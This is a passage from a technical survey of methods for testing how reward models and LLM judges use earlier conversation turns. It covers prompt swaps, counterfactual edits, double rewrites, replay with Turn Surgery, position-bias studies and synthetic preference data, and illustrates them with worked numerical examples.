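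These raw scores might reflect how high each prompt scores in general rather than how well it fits the response, but a further test makes that unlikely. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which thanked the user for the question and promised to help. The original prompt then ranked first only 19% to 21% of the time, so the scores evidently do depend on whether a response fits its prompt.

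Pairwise accuracy doesn't show how strongly a reward model penalizes a response paired with the wrong prompt. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained themselves, this penalty was about 2.8 standard deviations with regression on ratings and about 2.0 with Bradley-Terry training, yet accuracy on held-out pairs was almost the same (0.745 and 0.748).

### When the score falls but the margin stays

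In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from two datasets, replaced the prompt with random others, and rescored both responses with QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model. The margins between the two responses' scores still centred on their original values.

The two findings are compatible, because a wrong prompt can lower both responses' scores by three standard deviations without changing the gap between them. The model would then be using the prompt to check that a reply is on topic, but not to decide which of two on-topic replies is better. With a good grader, the gap should usually shrink under a random prompt, because two replies about income tax are about equally useless to someone who asked for a soup recipe, unless one is rude or dangerous.

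QRM-Llama3-8B had trained on both datasets, which weakens the result. It may have partly memorised which responses people preferred, and a wrong prompt would then reduce the margins less than it would for new responses. Repeating the test on held-out pairs would test for this.

Mao and colleagues also propose a way to split the margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the margin between the two responses under prompt $x$, and $\Delta r_2$ for the prompt-free part. They choose $\Delta r_2$ so that

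$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the first section. Subtracting $\Delta r_2$ removes the average preference between the two responses, so any preference that remains must come from the particular prompt. Suppose two equally weighted prompts have margins of 3 and 1. Then $\Delta r_2$ is 2, because $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ average to one half. Under the first prompt, 2 points of the margin are prompt-free and 1 is prompt-related. With more prompts, $\Delta r_2$ generally has to be found numerically. The left side of the equation falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so repeatedly halving the search range works.

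The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, which Mao and colleagues weight by how likely each one was to produce the two responses. For long responses, nearly all the weight could fall on the original prompt, since hardly any other prompt would lead to that exact text. The equation would then give $\Delta r_2 = \Delta r(x)$, and the entire margin would count as prompt-free, even for a model whose scores depend heavily on the prompt. The quality of the split therefore depends on how well the approximation spreads the weight over other prompts.

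Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with a small prompt-free margin and return the rest to the pool for later. They report that this improves both alignment and generalisation. They did not test earlier turns this way, but one could keep the latest message and both responses fixed, replace the earlier turns with turns from other conversations, and calculate how much of the margin does not depend on the history.

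A cleaner test makes the correct response depend on the prompt. In *RMGAP* (2026), a language model takes several responses to the same question and writes a prompt for each one that asks for its style. For a question about armed robbery, a short, formal response gets a prompt requesting a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one gets a prompt requesting an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. If each pair of responses is tested with both prompts, so that each response is correct once, a reward model that ignores the prompt will be right exactly half the time, however well it recognizes fluent writing.

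Three reward models from the Skywork series scored 64.7%, 68.0% and 70.0%. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was also one of the six models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, and in their test it gave the highest score to the right prompt for 99% of responses. So it almost always detects a reply to a different question, but is wrong on about three in ten pairs when the prompt only specifies what kind of answer the user wants. Earlier turns often specify the kind of answer too. The wheelchair message, for example, changes which answer to the last question is better, but not what the question is about.

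### Removing one search turn at a time

The studies above remove large blocks of text. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, remove one turn at a time, though they measure the likelihood of a correct answer rather than a reward score. Their policy answers factual questions by searching a collection of documents, often several times. Ordinary training rewards or penalises the whole sequence according to the final answer, so a useless search is rewarded whenever that answer is right.

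To score a search turn, Zhu and colleagues replace the query and the retrieved text together with a fixed placeholder that marks a deletion. All the other turns stay as they were. They then measure how likely the policy is to produce the known correct answer $a^*$, using the mean log-probability of its tokens:

$$\Delta_t = S(a^* \mid c_{\text{full}}) - S(a^* \mid c_{-t})$$

Here $S$ is the mean log-probability, $c_{\text{full}}$ the context with every search turn, and $c_{-t}$ the context with turn $t$ replaced. Suppose the correct answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 in the full context and 0.2 and 0.8 after the replacement. The mean log-probability falls from −0.31 to −0.92, so the turn has a leave-one-out effect of 0.61. A negative effect means the correct answer becomes more likely without the turn.

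Earlier methods compared the likelihood just before and just after each search. Zhu and colleagues argue that this undervalues early evidence. If the first search identifies a film's director and the second finds where she was born, the first may barely change the likelihood of the birthplace when its result arrives. Removing the first search from the complete sequence can have a larger effect. But that effect may still be very small, because the second query probably contains the director's name. The first search would then get almost no credit, even though the second depended on it.

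Before training, Zhu and colleagues limit extreme effects and compare each turn's effect with those of the other search turns in all the attempts at the same question. This comparison alone could reward a harmful turn. For example, a turn with an effect of −0.1 would earn a bonus if the others averaged −0.5. They therefore discard a turn's signal whenever the comparison reverses the sign of its effect.

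The trained policy's answers exactly matched the correct ones 32.6% of the time on average across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 27.3% for the best competing method that rewards individual steps. This suggests that the leave-one-turn effects are informative enough to train on, though it doesn't show that each turn's effect is accurate.

To apply the method to a reward model, one would replace the log-probability with the margin between two responses' scores. Zhu and colleagues leave out the policy's own final answer when they measure the likelihood, because its text could reveal the correct answer. This safeguard would be lost with a reward model, which has to read the responses to score them, so anything they repeat from a deleted turn remains in the input.

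## Rewriting and contradicting earlier turns

If a researcher deletes the wheelchair message from the Lisbon conversation, neither route is clearly better. Some readers might still prefer the step-free route, so it's hard to call any particular margin wrong. Suppose the researcher instead changes the message to say that the father is a keen runner. The number, order and speakers of the turns stay the same, but the shorter route with the stairs is now better. A reward model that uses the message properly should reverse its preference.

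This counterfactual edit can reveal failures that deletion can't. In an invented example, the step-free route leads by 1.4 with the wheelchair message and by 0.6 with the runner message. The lead shrinks by 0.8, so the message affects the scores, but the model still mistakenly recommends the step-free route to a runner. If deleting the message had given a lead of 1.0, nobody could say whether that lead was too large.

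### Making the edit

The researcher first chooses a fact that distinguishes the two responses and finds every turn that states it. The edit should change as little as possible. Replacing "uses a wheelchair" with "is a keen runner" keeps the message's length and tone, whereas rewriting the whole message could change both.

Next, someone has to check that the later turns still make sense. If the assistant later says "since your father uses a wheelchair", the edited conversation contradicts itself. Editing the assistant's message as well fixes this, but the result then measures the effect of both turns together.

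Finally, the reward model scores both responses in both versions, which gives four scores and two margins. Having people choose between the responses in each version also helps, because if the edit doesn't reverse their choice, there is no reason to expect it to reverse the model's. A control edit, such as changing "father" to "uncle", shows how much the margin moves when the change shouldn't matter.

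Some edits introduce a contradiction deliberately. In the peanut conversation, the user says "no peanuts" twice. Changing only the second statement to "peanuts are fine after all" tests whether the model lets a newer statement override an older one, since most people would conclude that the user has changed their mind. Testing whether the model uses the fact at all requires changing both statements.

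### Two edited dialogues

Dou and colleagues published two hand-edited dialogues with scores from their ordinary reward model and from a version retrained to pay more attention to relevant context. One is the laptop conversation from the first section. In the other, a user planning to switch to a plant-based diet asks for tips, and the response suggests preparing meals ahead, trying new recipes and perhaps seeing a nutritionist. The edited version keeps this response, but the user is now switching for ethical and environmental reasons and asks how else to reduce their environmental impact.

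| Dialogue | Model | Original score | Score after edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-based diet | Ordinary | 3.06 | 2.91 | −0.15 |
| Plant-based diet | Retrained | 2.89 | 1.57 | −1.32 |
| Laptop | Ordinary | 1.52 | 2.36 | +0.84 |
| Laptop | Retrained | 1.37 | 1.41 | +0.04 |

The retrained model looks better in both cases. In the diet dialogue, the response no longer answers the question after the edit, and only the retrained model's score drops much. In the laptop dialogue, gaming laptops are the wrong answer both before and after the edit, and only the retrained model's score stays about the same.

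But neither dialogue shows that the retrained model uses early turns. The diet edit rewrites three of the five messages, including the final request, so a model that used only that request could have lowered the response's score just as much. It's also unclear how far the score should fall, because the user is still switching to a plant-based diet after the edit and the response is still of some use.

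The laptop edit changes only the last request, apart from adding a comma and the word "they" to one assistant message. The user's earlier statement about work and browsing stays in both versions. A model that uses this statement would be expected to give a stable low score, but so would a model that gives this response a low score regardless of the user's needs. Telling the two apart would require editing the earlier statement, for example by having the user say that the laptop is mainly for gaming.

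Each dialogue also has only one response, so the comparison is between raw scores from different contexts, which can shift for reasons unrelated to the response. Scoring a second response to the edited diet question, such as advice to buy seasonal food and cycle to the shops, would have given a margin. Dou and colleagues picked the two dialogues to illustrate a failure, so these cases can't show how common it is.

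### Scenarios that reverse the right answer

Researchers can count such failures with RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"), a dataset that Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Each request is ambiguous on its own and comes with two responses and two contexts, each of which favours a different response.

In one example, the user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the request is placed in two scenarios. In the first, a high school student is writing the essay for a nutrition class and needs credible facts about nutrition and history. In the second, the student is preparing for a business competition and wants to stress the economic benefits. One response covers vitamins and the origins of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains.

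GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data. Pitis and colleagues then had people judge 100 samples of each type without seeing the labels. The judges agreed with the labels 95% of the time when the context was a scenario like those above, and 97% when it was a one-sentence criterion such as a request for verified nutritional facts.

A scorer that ignores the context gets exactly half of these comparisons right, as with the paired prompts in *RMGAP*, because it scores the same response higher in both scenarios and that response is right in only one.

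More generally, let $f$ be the share of pairs in which the scorer is right in both scenarios, $s$ the share in which it prefers the same response in both, and $w$ the share in which it is wrong in both. Since these cover every case apart from ties,

$$\text{accuracy} = f + \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad f - w = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

With $s = 1$, accuracy is 50%. Without any context, the nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 49.4% and 52.3%. The small departures from 50% suggest that the test set didn't always include both halves of a pair.

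Dou and colleagues ran their ordinary reward model, trained on HH-RLHF, on the RPR test set. When the scenario changed, the model switched to the newly correct response in 19% of cases and kept its old preference in the other 81%. If the test covered both scenarios for every pair, its accuracy was 59.5%, so the model used the scenarios a little.

Other reward models do much better. The table below gives Pitis and colleagues' pairwise accuracies for two ordinary reward models, a reward model they fine-tuned, and GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. The "system prompt" column comes from Multifaceted Bench, a separate set of 918 comparisons in which the context is an instruction placed before the user's message.

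| Model | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

By the formula above, an accuracy of 77.3% means that UltraRM followed the change of scenario in at least 55% of pairs, and 74.9% means that Mistral RM did so in at least 50%. The 19% figure therefore describes one model trained on one dataset and should not be quoted as typical of reward models. The fine-tuned model also shows how much the training data matters. It was Mistral RM trained further on about 34,000 examples from RPR and a general preference dataset, and its accuracy rose even on the system prompts, which were not in that training data.

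RPR is fairly easy, though. Pitis and colleagues designed it so that the right answer would be clear once the context was known. In the pineapple example, the nutrition scenario shares several words with the nutrition response, so a model could do well by matching vocabulary. They also tried contexts where matching words wouldn't help. One was an instruction to rate poor responses higher because the user was looking for bad examples. On 1,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a model that followed this instruction should mostly disagree with the original labels. UltraRM still agreed with them 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. Agreement fell from 77.6% to 64.8% for Mistral RM and from 72.0% to 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

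Part of this instruction addresses a grader, so it suits a judge better than a reward model trained to score replies to users. Even so, UltraRM's small change suggests its good RPR results come partly from matching topics.

The RPR conversations have only one turn, so these accuracies don't measure how well a model uses something the user mentioned several messages ago. The results also count only reversals. If a new scenario cut a lead from 2.0 to 0.1, the pair would count as unchanged. Reporting the margins would show such changes.

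### What else a rewrite changes

Writing thousands of edits by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write them. But when asked to change one thing, the model also tends to correct spelling, smooth grammar and add formatting, any of which can change the score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE* by rewriting the text twice, first to change the attribute of interest and then to change it back. The language model wrote both versions, so both should have the tidier spelling, and the difference between their scores should mostly reflect the attribute.

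They tested this on film reviews. The attribute was whether a review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos to a set percentage of the words in reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. One review with typos, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

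Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The correct effect is zero, which is the result of comparing the two rewrites.

Formally, let $R(x, y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be rewrites of $y$ with and without the attribute. The estimated effect for a response that has the attribute is

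$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

and for a response that lacks it,

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

In both cases, the version with the attribute comes first. The average of $\delta$ over all responses estimates the attribute's average effect. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased under two main assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when adding the attribute as when removing it. Second, these changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. The expected contribution of the accidental changes is then equal in both terms and cancels.

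As Reber and colleagues added more typos in the vowel test, the estimates from the original reviews and from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. They selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing long and short reviews directly gave a large false effect, a single rewrite gave a small but growing one, and the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

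For real reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT built one of these models to correct several biases of an earlier reward model, including a preference for long answers. The double rewrite suggests that the newer model reduced the length bias less than it seemed to, and that it may also have begun to penalise complexity.

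Reber and colleagues rewrote only responses, but the same method should work for an earlier turn if the reward is replaced with a margin. Suppose a user writes "my dads in a wheelchair btw", and the step-free route leads by 0.9. A language model changes the message to "My father is a keen runner", and the lead becomes −0.2. The model then rewrites the new message as "My father uses a wheelchair", and the lead is 0.7. The single-rewrite effect is 1.1, but 0.2 of that comes from the tidier wording, so the double-rewrite effect is 0.9. The estimate should be averaged over many conversations, because the accidental changes cancel only on average.

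User turns may be harder to rewrite than responses. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so Reber and colleagues had to add an instruction not to. Some attributes also don't fit some texts. For example, two rewrites for sentiment turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". For some attributes, the direction of the rewrite probably matters too, since shortening a message drops details that lengthening it again is unlikely to restore. Someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites to catch these problems.

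### Earlier tests with damaged dialogues

Early work on automatic dialogue evaluation damaged dialogues, which is easier than editing them carefully. In *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) replaced some of one speaker's replies in nearly 19,000 conversations between people with random replies from other conversations. Each genuine reply counted +1 and each random one −1, so a dialogue with eight replies, three of them random, had a total reward of 2. They trained small neural networks to predict this total using between 1 and 50 sentences of the dialogue.

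Predictions from one or three sentences correlated only weakly with the true totals, while those from ten or more correlated strongly, and 25 sentences worked best. But the total is the number of random replies in the whole dialogue, which favours longer histories because a network can't count replies missing from its input. The networks were also trained on damaged dialogues, whereas a perturbation test would normally damage the input to an existing evaluator.

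*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 existing language models as evaluators, prompting them to rate single responses and whole dialogues. The researchers also designed perturbations that lower a chosen quality, such as a response's relevance or a dialogue's coherence. A reliable evaluator should give the perturbed version a lower rating. They asked most of the models a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response is relevant to the context, and calculated the rating as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

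Perturbations like these don't need human ratings, since only the direction of the change matters. They help find evaluators that miss obvious damage. But a drop in the rating after a random reply may only mean that the evaluator detected something odd. In the wheelchair and runner versions of the Lisbon conversation, both texts are fluent and sensible, so a model has to use the fact that differs between them to get both comparisons right.

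### Fixed transcripts and replay

All the edits so far leave the later turns unchanged. This fixed-transcript method is suited to testing whether the reward model uses a particular piece of text. But in a real conversation, a different early message would have led to different replies. If the father had been a runner from the start, the assistant might have suggested a walking tour instead of three museums. Replay accounts for this by changing a turn and having the assistant regenerate its later replies.

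The two approaches can give very different results, and it's possible to use both. Let $m(t, z)$ be the margin between two fixed responses when the early turn is $t$ and the later turns are $z$. After an edit, the turn is $t'$ and the regenerated later turns are $z'$. Then

$$m(t', z') - m(t, z) = \big[m(t', z) - m(t, z)\big] + \big[m(t', z') - m(t', z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the fixed-transcript effect, and the second is the additional effect of the new replies. If the margin is 0.9 in the original, 0.4 with only the early turn edited, and −0.6 after replay, the edit lowers the margin by 0.5 and the new replies lower it by another 1.0.

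The assistant writes the new replies, so a different assistant could change the result even if the reward model stayed the same. Replies also vary from run to run, so a reliable average requires several replays. If the assistant also writes new final responses, there is no longer a fixed pair to compare, which brings back the problems with raw scores.

Keeping the user's messages fixed isolates the assistant's part, but real users respond to what the assistant says. In the Lisbon conversation, the user asks which of the museums opens on Mondays, which makes no sense if the replayed assistant has suggested a walking tour instead. A simulated user could adapt, but the simulator's choices would then also affect the result.

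### Turn Surgery

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used replay to find which of an assistant's replies affect how a conversation turns out. Their method, Turn Surgery, replaces one earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", keeps all the user's messages, and has the same model regenerate its later replies. An automatic check then scores the final answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the correct one. The study uses no reward model, so its results concern task success rather than reward scores.

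The conversations come from a benchmark that splits a complete instruction into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several messages. Li and colleagues tested five language models on six kinds of task, including maths, coding and database queries. In 977 conversations, the model did clearly worse than when it received the whole instruction at once. They selected 237 of these, at most eight for each combination of model and task, and replaced each earlier assistant reply, one at a time. This gave 1,440 valid replays, or about six per conversation.

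On average, replacing a reply raised the final score by 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. With each conversation weighted equally, 57.6% of replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement raised the score in 151 of the 237 conversations, and more than one did in 100 of those. Of the 157 conversations scored as pass or fail, 76 had at least one replacement that changed the result from fail to pass.

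The effect was almost unrelated to the distance between the replaced reply and the last user message (rank correlation of −0.005), so dropping the oldest replies first would not be a good way to find the harmful ones.

These results probably overstate the effect of single replies. All 237 conversations had gone badly the first time, so some would have gone better on a second try without any edit. If an unedited replay succeeded 10% of the time, and the replays were independent, about 47% of failed conversations would succeed at least once in six tries. That is close to the 48% that Li and colleagues observed among the pass-or-fail tasks. They compared each replay with the original outcome and not with an unedited replay, so their figures can't separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of trying again.

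Their repeatability test suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. They took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 conversations, all three runs gave the same outcome (helped, hurt or no effect). The outcome varied in the other 17, even though the models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness.

In a broader test, Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier assistant replies at once in 2,973 conversations, including many that had gone well. The average score rose by only 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). Among the pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failures became successes, and 15% of the successes became failures. The effects also varied a lot by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions correctly but fell by 0.133 on coding, where an earlier draft of the program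 is presumably worth keeping.

"Acknowledged" is usually much shorter than the reply it replaces, so the shorter context might have caused the improvement. To check, Li and colleagues repeated the word until it matched the original reply's length. In 264 conversations they tested both ways, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. So length alone doesn't explain the gain, although a long run of the same word is unusual in a conversation and could itself affect the scores.

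One could adapt Turn Surgery to a reward model by replacing an assistant reply, regenerating the later ones, and scoring the same two final responses in the original and replayed conversations. Regenerating the same later replies without the replacement would show how much the margin between the two scores changes from regeneration alone.

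## Placing the same content at different turns

If deleting an early message barely changes the margin but deleting a late one changes it a lot, the reward model may be worse at using early turns, or the early message may have mattered less. To find out which, a researcher can move one informative message to the start, middle or end of the conversation while keeping its wording, the number of turns and the total length the same.

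### Moving one message

The researcher can't simply move the wheelchair message in the Lisbon conversation, because the messages around it depend on their order. She could instead write five short exchanges that make sense in any order, followed by the question about how to get to the museum. In one exchange the user says that her father uses a wheelchair, and in the other four she chats about topics such as her flight and the weather. The assistant answers each with something like "Thanks, good to know", since a reply that mentioned ramps would repeat the information about the wheelchair. The researcher would move the user's message and the reply together so that the speakers still alternate.

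This also shifts the small talk, which might change the margin by itself. To allow for that, the researcher scores every arrangement twice, once with the wheelchair message and once with the version in which the father is a keen runner. The effect of the fact at position $k$ is

$$e_k = m_k(\text{wheelchair}) - m_k(\text{runner})$$

where $m_k$ is the step-free route's lead over the route with stairs when the message is in exchange $k$. Anything that the arrangement adds to both leads cancels.

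| Invented numbers | Lead with wheelchair | Lead with runner | Effect of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Third exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fifth exchange | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Here the fact has four times as much effect in the fifth exchange as in the first. Most of this difference would be missed by looking only at the wheelchair column, because the step-free route wins by a wide margin in every row. Only the runner column shows that the model gets the answer wrong when the fact comes early.

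In a conversation of fixed length, moving a message earlier also moves it further from the response. Adding small talk before the message helps separate these two effects, because it increases the message's distance from the start but not from the response. Some facts also go out of date. "I'm starving" probably means less twenty messages later, so people should also judge each arrangement of facts like that.

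Comparing naturally early messages with naturally late ones can't isolate the effect of position, because their content differs too. The last message usually contains the request, so deleting it would change the score more even if the model used every turn equally well. Early facts also have more chances to be repeated later, and repetition lowers their leave-one-out effect. Turn Surgery reports a near-zero correlation between a reply's distance from the end and the effect of replacing it, but each reply stayed in its original position, so differences in content could have cancelled a real effect of position.

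### An unsafe turn in a spoken dialogue

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) ran a large experiment that comes close to this design, but they tested judges rather than reward models. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, across eight categories, such as violence and deception, and five levels of severity, while the other turns stayed the same. Speech software then read the new text in an imitation of the original speaker's voice. Each judge rated the safety of the whole dialogue from 0 to 1, where 1 is safe. Most of the judges were audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text.

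To measure sensitivity, Ivry and Watanabe calculated how far the average rating fell below that of the harmless dialogues at each severity level, and took the smallest of the five drops. Position bias compares the sensitivity to an unsafe turn $k$ with the sensitivity to an unsafe first turn, in dialogues of $\ell$ turns:

$$\text{PB}^{(\ell,k)} = \text{Sens}^{(\ell,k)} - \text{Sens}^{(\ell,1)}$$

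If the sensitivity is 0.5 for the last turn and 0.2 for the first, the position bias is 0.3. The main results are for the last turn ($k = \ell$) and average the absolute bias over the eight dialogue lengths.

| Judge | Input | Sensitivity | Average absolute position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and transcript | 0.231 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Transcript | 0.229 | 0.029 |

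A third model, Audio Flamingo 3, had a position bias of 0.070 and a sensitivity of 0.280 when it received correct transcripts. Ivry and Watanabe also measured how often each judge ordered the severity levels correctly. The average gap in this rate between the first and last turns was 0.141 for Llama, 0.037 for MERaLiON with audio alone, and 0.016 for Audio Flamingo 3 with audio and transcripts. When they compared middle turns with the first turn, position bias was again large for some judges and depended on the type of input.

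Different prompts could explain part of the tenfold increase in Qwen2-Audio's dependence on position when audio was added. Ivry and Watanabe chose the most sensitive prompt for each set-up, which was a basic prompt for the transcript alone and a prompt containing scored examples when they added audio. The sensitivities may also not be very stable, since a separate comparison of six audio models in the same paper gives −0.015 and −0.114 for the two Qwen2-Audio set-ups.

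Averaging absolute values also hides the direction of the effect, so you can't tell from a bias of 0.310 whether Llama reacted more to the first turn or the last. It exaggerates small effects too, because with only about a dozen dialogues of each length, chance differences between turns would produce an average above zero even for a judge with no position bias. Chance is unlikely to explain values around 0.3, but it could account for much of the 0.029.

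The experiment also varies the content, because GPT-4o wrote new unsafe text for each turn and only the category and intended severity stayed the same. The other turns didn't change, so a threat in the first turn of a ten-turn dialogue is followed by nine turns in which nobody reacts to it. A sensible listener might take that threat less seriously than one in the last turn. Ivry and Watanabe had people rate 100 of the unsafe dialogues, and the raters called them unsafe 97% of the time. But the published ratings are broken down by severity rather than position, so it isn't clear how much the position of the unsafe turn should matter. Inserting the same unsafe sentence at each turn and having people rate every version would address both problems.

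### A judge's own earlier verdicts

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, reports that position made no difference in a different kind of history, where a judge assesses many items in one long conversation. Developers sometimes use this setup to save money, and Temkit tested whether earlier verdicts affect the next one. The earlier turns are the judge's work on other items, so ideally they should have no effect at any position, whereas an unsafe turn in a dialogue under review should affect the rating wherever it is.

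The position test used two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, to judge 21 pieces of code. For each piece, the judge received a history of 50 questions and answers, then classified the code as ready for production or not. Five of these turns were skewed towards "no", and the other 45 were evenly split between "yes" and "no". The skewed turns came first, last, or spread through the conversation. The bias score is the change in how often the judge gave a particular answer, compared with a conversation with no history.

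| History | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Five skewed turns at the start of 50 | −0.36 |
| Five skewed turns at the end of 50 | −0.39 |
| Five skewed turns spread through 50 | −0.38 |
| Five skewed turns and nothing else | −0.32 |
| Fifty skewed turns | −0.39 |

The three placements did not differ significantly on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses ranks to compare several groups (H = 0.19, p = 0.91). Temkit concludes that five skewed turns are enough to produce the shift wherever they appear.

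A non-significant result doesn't show that the placements are equal, though. In a related test on the same models and items, the bias scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. With 42 scores per placement, treated as independent, the difference between two placements would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the test could easily have missed a true difference of 0.1. To show equivalence, Temkit would need to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 0.05, and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

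The balanced turns cause a bigger problem. In that related test, 50 balanced turns alone gave bias scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama. Their average, −0.375, is almost exactly what Temkit found for all three placements. The five skewed turns may therefore have added nothing to the effect of the other 45. If so, they had no effect that could vary with their position. Factual questions, such as asking for the capital of France, would have been better filler because 50 of them shifted the scores much less (−0.05 and −0.18).

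Even the direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit interprets negative scores as a move towards "no", but by the paper's own formula, a negative score after a mostly "no" history means "no" became less common. The token probabilities agree with the formula, since "Yes" became more likely in both models after such a history. *AMEL* is therefore weak evidence against position effects, and it has little bearing on reward models, which normally score each conversation separately.

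### The order of answer options

Researchers also use "position bias" for the effect of reordering options within a single message. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this effect in five reward models. The user's message asks a question and lists four possible answers in a sentence. The reward model scores each answer as a separate reply, and it is right if the correct answer gets the highest score. Fein and colleagues compared accuracy when the correct answer was listed first with accuracy when it was listed last. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

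| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (facts) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

This is a proper swap because the message's words and the correct reply stay the same. It shows that trained reward models can be sensitive to order even when it is irrelevant. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured the last option, while the other four generally favoured the first.

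But the options are only a few words apart in one message, and each reply repeats one of them word for word. Using a fact from several turns ago is a different task, so a model that favours the first option in a list may still give little weight to the first turn of a conversation. A judge that sees two responses in one prompt can also be biased by their order, but a reward model can't have this bias because it scores each response separately.

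Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They averaged the final hidden states for cases where the correct answer came first, did the same for cases where it came last, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the model's internal representation associated with order, which they removed from each hidden state before calculating the score. On GSM8K, the gap fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points for DeBERTa, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 for the Skywork Llama model. A similar method might reduce a general preference for late turns, but it couldn't help if an early fact never reached the final hidden state.

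### Why training might favour late turns

Dou and colleagues suggest that reward models neglect early turns because of their training data. In the training and validation sets of HH-RLHF, they found relevant segments throughout the context, but especially near the end. They consider this normal, since people usually reply to what someone has just said, but argue that the usual training method turns it into a bias. This is plausible, because a model learns little about using earlier turns from pairs it can judge by the last message. It would also fit their finding that accuracy fell only slightly when they masked the start of the context.

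Dou and colleagues didn't test the cause directly. That would require training two reward models on the same conversations, one with the informative exchange placed early and the other with it placed late, and then running the wheelchair and runner test on both. They consider a dataset with evenly distributed information too expensive to build in many cases, but synthetic conversations would be enough here. They also divided the context into tenths rather than turns. In a short conversation, the last few tenths may all belong to the latest message, so the distribution doesn't show how often an earlier turn decides a pair.

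Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that standard preference datasets contain mostly single-turn pairs, or longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Judging the longer pairs can still require earlier turns. Two replies to the last Lisbon question differ only in the final turn, yet the first message decides which is better. But such pairs never compare two conversations in which one assistant did a better job throughout.

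*MUSIC* creates pairs like that automatically. It cuts off an existing conversation at a random turn and continues it in two versions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. In the preferred version, the assistant answers normally. In the rejected version, the assistant invents a request that is closely related to the user's but not the same, then answers that one well. Only the answer goes into the conversation. If the user asks for a day trip from Lisbon, the assistant might give a good plan for a day in Lisbon itself. The simulated user then responds, and the process repeats at the next turn.

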